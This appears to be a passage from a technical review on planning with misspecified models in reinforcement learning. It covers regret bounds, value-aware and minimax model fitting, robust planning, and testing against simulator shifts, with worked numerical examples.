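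Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two actions, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and no reward estimate is off by more than zeta. If the agent picks the action with the higher estimate, it can lose up to 2 zeta. Under the regularised objective, the loss is the KL divergence from the agent's policy to the best one, divided by eta. This loss is at most eta zeta^2/2. With zeta = 0.1 and eta = 1, the maximum loss is 0.2 for picking the higher estimate and the bound is 0.005 under the regularised objective.

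Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a similar result for an agent that learns over T episodes of H steps. Its total regret is at most of the order of

eta H^2 d + eta H^3 T zeta^2,

leaving out logarithmic factors, where d is now the eluder dimension and zeta is the misspecification. The permanent loss per episode is therefore of the order of eta H^3 zeta^2, compared with a loss linear in zeta in Li and Yang's theorem.

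The two values of zeta measure different things. Hong and colleagues define zeta as the largest error with which the agent's class of value functions can fit one regularised value-iteration update. An L1 error of eps in a transition model can change such an update by up to about H eps/2. Substituting this for zeta gives a permanent loss of order eta H^5 eps^2, which is small only when eps is very small compared with the horizon.

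The regret also compares the agent with the best policy under the penalised objective, so a policy with low regret may still earn much less reward than the unpenalised optimum. Weakening the penalty means raising eta, which raises the bound. In the two-action example with zeta = 0.1, eta zeta^2/2 exceeds the ordinary limit of 0.2 once eta is above 40. Hong and colleagues add that regularisation may give little protection when reward errors are occasionally very large.

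### Experiments with blended models

Eriksson and colleagues tested their method on problems that have several of these features. The first was *Chain*, a row of states with the highest reward at the far end. The agent walks forwards or backwards, but with some probability it slips and moves the opposite way. The slip probabilities in the source models were 0.01, 0.20 and 0.50, and those in the test environments ranged from 0 to 0.50. The method learned faster than an agent that built its model from scratch, whether or not the source models could reproduce the environment.

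Chain is a mild test of misspecification. Blending two slip probabilities can give any value between them, so blends of these source models match every environment with a slip probability of 0.01 or more. Below that, the realisability gap is at most 0.02. The theorem assumes the agent knows the rewards, but in the main version of the test the agent had to learn them. Two methods that transferred learned policies and values did very well on Chain, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this was partly because these methods also carried over information about the rewards.

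The next two tasks were linear-quadratic. In one, a single motor moved two joints towards a central position, and in the other, two motors moved six joints. Joint stiffness varied between environments. Over 10 new environments for each task, the blended model learned faster than all the alternatives and in some cases performed better at the end. These results show that blending can work well in practice, but they do not test the theorem, because it requires rewards between 0 and 1 and the rewards in these tasks have no lower limit.

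To examine misspecification more directly, Eriksson and colleagues varied gravity, the two masses and the pole's length in CartPole, which they also treated as a linear-quadratic problem. They plotted regret (their term for planning loss) against the KL divergence between the true environment and the best blend. Regret was higher where the divergence was larger. The plot omits runs with zero regret because it was meant to show which models perform badly, so it cannot show how often a wrong model causes no loss, or the average loss at a given divergence.

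The slope of the plot could in principle help distinguish the theories. For linear models with the same Gaussian noise, KL divergence is proportional to the squared prediction error. If the loss is quadratic in the model error, as Mania and colleagues proved for small errors, regret should be proportional to the divergence, which gives a slope of 1 on the plot's logarithmic axes. If the loss is instead proportional to the L1 error, the slope should be about one half for small errors. Eriksson and colleagues drew a flexible curve through the points and did not report a slope.

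They also ran the method on 100 target environments at six levels of divergence. When a blend could match the target, the agent identified it quickly and reached zero regret, which they attribute partly to the environment being almost deterministic. When no blend could match it, the method still learned faster than starting from scratch, but its final performance fell as the divergence grew and was poor at the highest level. The six levels measure the target's distance from the centre of the set of blends, not from the nearest blend, so a target can be far from the centre and still have a realisability gap of zero. The experiment therefore shows that the method does worse in very different environments, but not how much loss a given gap causes.

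## Fitting and planning with the gap in mind

An agent that expects its model class to be wrong has alternatives to fitting by likelihood and planning as if the fitted model were true. It can fit only what it needs for planning, plan cautiously, fall back on observed frequencies, or give up some reward to collect data that ordinary operation would never produce. Each choice changes a different part of the bound.

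### Fitting only what affects value

The L1 distance enters the simulation lemma only as a limit on the one-step error in value. Let xi be the largest one-step error over all state-action pairs, using the optimal values of M-hat. Even-Dar and Mansour's argument with value iteration then gives

planning loss ≤ 2 gamma xi / (1-gamma).

Since xi is at most eps/(2(1-gamma)), this bound is never worse than the centred one, and it can be far better. Suppose an electronic billboard in view of the car's camera shows one of 100 adverts at random at each step. Every model in the class predicts the traffic perfectly but always predicts the same advert. The L1 distance to the truth is 0.99 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.98, close to the maximum of 2, so the L1 bounds are vacuous unless the horizon is very short. But the adverts don't affect the traffic or the rewards, so the model's optimal values are the same whichever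 advert is showing. This makes xi zero and the plan optimal.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* makes the same point with the example of a television playing static. A model without the static gives the correct value to policies that ignore the screen. The paper concludes that this is true of every policy, but a policy of braking whenever a certain advert appears would have a different value in the model, although no sensible planner would choose it.

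Grimm and colleagues named this idea *value equivalence* in 2020. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if one value-iteration update gives the same result in both models for every policy and value function in those sets. The larger the sets, the fewer models are equivalent to the true environment.

Some errors remain as harmful as before. In the worst-case driving example, the model confuses an ordinary day with the states that have the most extreme values, a wreck or a perfect route. Xi is 0.5, and the new bound is 99, the same as the centred bound.

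A restricted class can also force a choice between predicting the outcomes that matter for the decision and predicting the rest. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* gives an example with two candidate programs, one that succeeds with probability 0.8 and one that succeeds with probability 0.3. Each run also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no log entries, which are "yes" with probability 0.1 for the better program and 0.9 for the worse one. The class uses a single probability for all eleven outcomes of a program. Maximum likelihood sets it to 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one, so the agent always picks the worse program and loses 0.5 in success probability. If the same class is fitted to success alone, the agent picks the better program. Even one irrelevant entry would be enough to reverse the ranking under maximum likelihood, since the fitted probabilities would be 0.45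 for the better program and 0.60 for the worse one.

The paper's system, ForeCritic, was trained on 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs, labelled by real runs, to pick the better program in each pair. It was right on 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, while general-purpose language models were right on 53% to 62%. Those models had no training on the labelled pairs, so the comparison does not show how much predicting the winner directly helped.

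### Which values, and which states?

The main difficulty is that the agent does not know the relevant values while fitting the model, because they depend on the plan, and the plan depends on the model.

*Value-aware model learning* (VAML), which Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski introduced in 2017, fits a model to keep the one-step error small for every value function in a chosen class. For each state-action pair, it computes the largest one-step error over the class, then chooses the model that minimizes the average square of these errors over the data. If the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1/(1-gamma), the largest one-step error equals the L1 distance times 1/(2(1-gamma)), and VAML has no advantage over L1 fitting. A smaller class is more useful but may omit the value function needed for planning.

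Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, object that VAML still averages over the recorded data without accounting for which states the plan will visit. For example, on the mountain road from the section on data, value depends only on whether the car is working or wrecked, so VAML ranks the two models by their mean squared error in wreck probability. Like least squares, it selects model A, which badly underestimates the danger of the pass, over model B, which estimates it correctly.

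Voloshin and colleagues add weights to the loss. For a model P, a weight function w and a value function V, their loss is

L(w, V, P) = average over the data of w(s, a) × ( average of V under P(. | s, a) - V(observed next state) ).

If w is the ratio of a policy's discounted visits to the frequency of each pair in the data, and V is the policy's value in P, then gamma L is exactly the error in that policy's value. The learner knows neither, so it picks a class W of weights and a class of value functions. It then chooses the model whose largest absolute loss over both classes is smallest. With unlimited data,

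planning loss ≤ 2 gamma × min over P of max over w and V of |L(w, V, P)|,

provided the classes contain the right weights and values for the best policy and for the optimal policy of every model. Here the loss is an average over starting states rather than the worst case.

In the mountain road example, suppose the classes contain the true weights for both roads and the values of both roads in both models. The largest value of gamma |L| is 7.96 for model A and 3.52 for model B, so the learner selects B, takes the main road and loses nothing. The bound on the loss is still 7.0, partly because the learner also tests weights from one road with values from the other.

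The bound does not contain eps_real. Its permanent part is the smallest worst-case value error in the class, which is zero in the billboard example. If the classes of weights and values are also wrong, a misspecification lemma by Voloshin and colleagues adds a term inside the bound:

planning loss ≤ 2 gamma ( min over P of max over h of |L(h, P)| + eps_H ).

Here h is a function that stands in for the product w × V, and eps_H measures how well the available functions can match the true products. (The left side of the printed lemma compares one policy's value in two environments, but the proof bounds the planning loss.) The agent cannot compute eps_H, because it depends on the true environment. Adding functions reduces eps_H but increases the first term, and with a rich enough set only the true model has zero loss.

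The method's experiments show another trade-off, between evaluating a given policy accurately and planning well. In a noisy linear control problem, the models could predict only a single next state. As Voloshin and colleagues enlarged the class, their loss selected models that evaluated the given policy more accurately, but planning with those models would have given a worse policy than planning with the true coefficients. Using more weight functions shifted the choice back towards models that were good for planning.

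On CartPole, the loss reduced the error in evaluating a policy by nearly a factor of ten compared with maximum likelihood. In a pendulum task with few recordings, it produced good policies, while maximum likelihood and VAML produced policies worse than the one that collected the data. All the methods in the pendulum test also penalised states where several learned models disagreed, so the result applies to the loss combined with that penalty.

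### Losses that prefer a wrong model

A value-aware loss can also be biased when outcomes are random. One common shortcut is to sample a next state from the model and compare its value with the value of the observed next state. The average squared difference is then

(difference of the average values)^2 + variance of the value in reality + variance of the value in the model.

The last term penalises a model for correctly predicting uncertainty. At the junction, where the approaching driver gives way with probability 0.7, the outcomes have values 10 and 0. If the learner can choose any probability p that the driver gives way, the loss is 100 × (0.7 - 0.4p). This is 42 for the true model and 30 for a model in which everyone gives way, so the learner picks the second model. With a side-road reward of 0.99, the car then pulls out and loses 2.6. Voloshin and colleagues find the same failure in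 a version of VAML that uses absolute instead of squared errors.

*Calibrated* value-aware losses remove the bias, so that the true model minimises them. One such loss averages the value over the model's predictions before comparing it with the observed value. The loss at the junction then becomes 100 × ((p - 0.7)^2 + 0.21), which is smallest at p = 0.7.

This correction only partly repairs the reward-prediction loss that Jiang criticises, which gave a wrong model an error of 1/4 and the true model an error of 1/2. Averaging first lowers the true model's error to 1/4, so the two models tie. The loss still fails to distinguish them because it replays the recorded actions whatever state the model reaches, whereas a good policy would choose its action after seeing the state. Comparing the value of the next state under that policy does distinguish them, since the value is 1 in reality and 1/2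 in the wrong model.

### Fitting against the policy that would exploit the model

Another reply to the unknown value function is to protect against every policy the agent might choose. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes choosing the model that solves

min over P-hat of max over pi of |V(pi, M*) - V(pi, M-hat)|.

The planning loss is then at most twice this minimum. In the mountain road example, model A's worst error is 7.96 on the pass, and model B's is 1.59 on the main road. The learner picks B, so the loss is at most 3.2.

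The agent cannot evaluate every policy in the real environment, so the practical version replaces the policies with a *critic*, a function trained to tell real next states from predicted ones. The model learns to make the critic's task as hard as possible. If the average total variation distance on the data is tv and the critic is ideal, no policy's value is wrong by more than

gamma × kappa × tv / (1-gamma)

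for rewards between 0 and 1. Here kappa is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, multiplied by 1/(1-gamma), so the bound again has two factors of the horizon.

The critic also makes the fit less focused on value. It takes the whole next state as input, so in the billboard example its score would also depend on the adverts. The total variation distance is 0.99 with perfect traffic predictions and 1 with completely wrong ones, so the score would barely reflect the errors that matter. The paper acknowledges that the critic version can be too conservative. The paper's argument that the method beats maximum likelihood under misspecification relies on the method ignoring irrelevant noise, which the objective over policies does but this critic does not.

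To find data that expose the model's flaws, the paper uses an agent whose reward at each step is the size of the model's error there. If values change smoothly between states, the error in any policy's value is at most the maximum total reward such an agent can collect, times a smoothness constant. The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem proves only the upper limit. Large model errors therefore need not cause large value errors, and the agent might spend its time in front of the billboard. In continuous control tasks, the full method cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained entirely in simulation performed close to optimally in the real environment.

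### Planning for the worst nearby model

*Robust planning* keeps the fitted model M-hat, but the agent maximises the worst return over all models within L1 distance eps of M-hat at every state-action pair, rather than the return in M-hat itself. The only change to value iteration is that, before each update, it moves a probability of up to eps/2 from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest.

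The guarantee follows in three steps. The true environment is one of the models considered, so the robust plan earns at least its own worst-case value there. That is no less than the worst-case value of pi*, because the plan maximises the worst case. Finally, every model considered is within eps of M-hat and therefore within 2 eps of M*, so the exact bound for one policy limits how much value pi* can lose between M* and any of them. Together,

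planning loss ≤ 1/(1-gamma) - 1/(1-gamma(1-eps)).

| eps, at gamma = 0.99 | Worst loss, ordinary planning | Bound, robust planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | 39.7 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 66.2 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 99.5 | 66.4 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 83.2 |

For small errors, both columns are close to gamma eps/(1-gamma)^2, so robust planning does not remove a factor of the horizon. It does better at larger errors, where ordinary planning can lose all the attainable value.

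In the worst-case driving example with eps = 0.01, the main road's worst-case value is 50.3. The back road's worst case replaces the perfect route with a wreck, which is what happens in reality, and its value is 66.9r. When the reward r is just above 0.505, this value is 33.8, so the robust driver takes the main road and loses nothing, while the ordinary driver loses 66.2. When r is just above 0.751, the back road also has the higher worst-case value. The robust driver then takes it and loses 49.7, so no smaller bound on the robust driver's loss is possible.

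Robust planning can lose value when the model is correct. With r = 0.75, the robust driver stays on the main road, which is worth 66.9 in the model, instead of taking the back road, which is worth 83.3. The loss is 16.4, and in general it can be as high as 33.1, whereas ordinary planning in a correct model loses nothing.

The agent also has to guess eps. Let D(x) be the exact bound for one policy when the L1 error is x, and let rho be the radius the planner uses. If rho is too small, the set of models may not contain the truth, but it contains a model within eps - rho of it. The same argument gives

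planning loss ≤ D(eps + rho) + D(eps - rho).

Setting the radius rho to 0 gives the bound for ordinary planning, and setting it to the true error eps gives the robust bound. With eps = 0.01, a radius of 0.005 lowers the bound only from 66.2 to 62.5. With a radius of 0.002, a driver with r = 0.6 still takes the back road and loses 59.9. If rho is larger than eps, the bound is D(eps + rho), which stays below 66.2 until rho is almost three times eps. Overestimating the error is therefore safer for the guarantee than underestimating it, though it makes the plan more cautious than necessary.

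*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* argues that robust methods often need a set of possible models known in advance, which an agent with a learned model does not have. Where data are plentiful, the agent can build such a set from observed frequencies. After 2,000 encounters at the junction, the best blend of American and British traffic is about 0.2 from the observed frequencies, which are within 0.073 of the truth with 99% confidence. A radius of 0.27 around the blend is therefore enough to include the truth, but so is a much smaller radius of 0.073 around the frequencies. Once the agent has enough data to measure the gap at a junction, it no longer needs the blend there.

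### Falling back on observed frequencies

Meta-MLEMTRL, an extension by Eriksson and colleagues, chooses at random between the blend and the observed frequencies. At each step, the agent refits both, then picks the blend with probability proportional to p times its likelihood, or the frequencies with probability proportional to 1 - p times theirs, where p is the prior weight on the blend, between 0 and 1. It then plans in the model it picked, takes one action and records the result.

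At the junction, the best blend predicts that drivers give way with probability 0.8. If exactly 70% of the observed drivers give way, each encounter multiplies the odds in favour of the frequencies over the blend by 1.029 on average. The table gives the chance that the agent still picks the blend.

| Encounters | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 98% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 86% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 26% |
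| 500 | below 0.001% | 0.008% |

If the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair, the realisability gap disappears from the bound in the limit, leaving only the sampling error of ordinary counting.

With many state-action pairs, the rule can switch away from the blend too early. Suppose the agent has made 20 transitions from 20 different pairs, and the blend gave each observed outcome a probability of 0.5. The frequencies give each outcome a probability of 1, because it is the only one recorded for its pair. The data are therefore about a million times more likely under the frequencies, and even with p = 0.99, the blend's probability falls to about one in 10,000. The agent then plans with one observation per pair, when the blend would help most. A penalty for each free parameter, as is standard in statistical model selection, would be a more reliable correction than a fixed p.

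They varied p in an ablation over 10 new tasks and plotted the average reward over time, but did not recommend a value. At p = 1 the agent uses only the blend, and at p = 0 only the frequencies. The algorithm makes a single choice for the whole environment, so it cannot use frequencies at a busy junction and the blend on a road the car has never seen.

The fallback cannot correct the blend where the agent never goes, and Eriksson and colleagues' agent always follows its current plan.

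### Paying for data where the simulator is wrong

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) examines when an operator should try actions that look suboptimal in the simulator. The operator runs many similar units, such as vending machines, and uses a simulator fitted to past data. An unrecorded variable, such as the level of demand, may have shifted since the data were collected. The paper measures value as total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of periods.

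If nothing has changed since the simulator was fitted, no strategy can beat the policy that is optimal in it. If something has changed, refitting to data from that policy may not help. In one of their examples, action a0 has a constant reward, while the reward of a1 starts lower and rises by a fixed amount each time the operator takes a0. The operator never tries a1, so the fitted model never changes. Suppose a0 gives a reward of 0.1, and the reward of a1 starts at 0 and rises by 0.001 per period. Over 1,001 periods the operator collects about 100, but would have collected about 203 more by switching to a1 at the right time. In general, this loss grows with the square of the number of periods, however often the operator refits.

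Their theorem on the value of a designed test assumes that demand is a mixture of a few *regimes*, that the operator knows how each action performs in each regime, and that only the shares of the regimes have changed. For example, a machine may face demand for 2, 5 or 10 cans a day, and the operator can stock 5 or 10. Each can sold earns 1 and each unsold can costs 0.5. A machine that stocks 5 sells out under both medium and high demand, so the operator can learn the share of low demand from its sales, but not how the rest divides between medium and high.

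| Shares of low, medium and high demand | Average sales when stocking 5 | Profit, stocking 5 | Profit, stocking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 (simulator) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.35 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 (after the shift) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The shift leaves the sales data unchanged on average, so refitting never detects it. Stocking 10 cans in a few machines for a day would reveal it, because those machines would sell an average of 7.4 cans instead of the 4.9 that the simulator predicts.

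The theorem compares an operator who runs one such test with one who only refits. It assumes that the operator observes averages without sampling noise and that the units' starting states stop mattering after a while. The difference in total value is the gain from the test's data minus the cost of running the test, and the gain depends on the case:

- If the shift has ended and every mixture consistent with the ordinary data leads to the same policy, the gain is zero. This would happen in the example if an unsold can cost 5, because stocking 5 would then be better than stocking 10 however demand divided between medium and high.
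- If the shift has ended, refitting stays on a worse policy, and the test supplies the missing information, the gain is at least (number of units) × (periods left) × (difference in average reward per period), minus a constant per unit. In the example, the difference is 2 per machine per day.
- If the shift is continuing and refitting would find the better policy only after a delay, the gain is at least proportional to the number of units and the length of the delay, after corrections for the speed of the shift and a constant per unit.

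The theorem therefore assumes that the class of mixtures contains the truth. The test removes an estimation error that ordinary operation would never reduce, but it does not remove a realisability gap. A test on Indian roads could identify the driving company's best blend of America and Britain, but it could not make that blend match India. To match India, the company would have to use the new data outside the class, as in the frequency fallback.

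A test also causes a loss when nothing has changed. In the example, the simulator estimates that stocking 10 cans loses 1.75 per machine per day. Parikh and colleagues consider a shift that affects only actions the current policy never takes, where each trial of such an action loses at least c in an unchanged system. They prove that detecting this shift with probability 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has an expected loss of at least 0.85c. This lower bound is small because it counts only the need to try the action at all, and noisy sales would require more trials. Their procedure caps the simulated loss from tests, which also caps the real loss, up to the simulator's errors.

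The simulation covered 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than about 3%. When it was expensive and the shift affected only a few areas, refitting did best if ordinary sales did not reveal the shift, gaining 12% to 18% except when the shift was slowest. Tests were most useful when mistakes were expensive and the shift was widespread. The table gives results for that setting relative to the original policy. Two strategies explore continuously. Thompson sampling plans in a randomly drawn model, and UCB adds a bonus to actions with little data.

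| Strategy | Median gain, hidden shift | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| Limited tests | +72% | about 2 points below refitting |
| Refitting only | +51% | about +1% |
| Thompson sampling | +50% | -87% to -96% |
| UCB | +35% | -16% to -30% |

The tests' advantage over refitting varied with the speed of the shift, from 21 percentage points at one moderate speed to 5 or less at three of the five speeds. In simulations of only 27 machines with random demand, a similar test procedure had a smaller advantage, between 0.8 and 4.5 points, because chance variation helped refitting move away from the old policy. Parikh and colleagues ran each exploring strategy at only one setting, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

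The simulator helped decide whether to test and how much to spend, but not which test to run. In the setting where mistakes were expensive and the shift was widespread, choosing tests at random from the same list did as well as ranking them by simulated gain.
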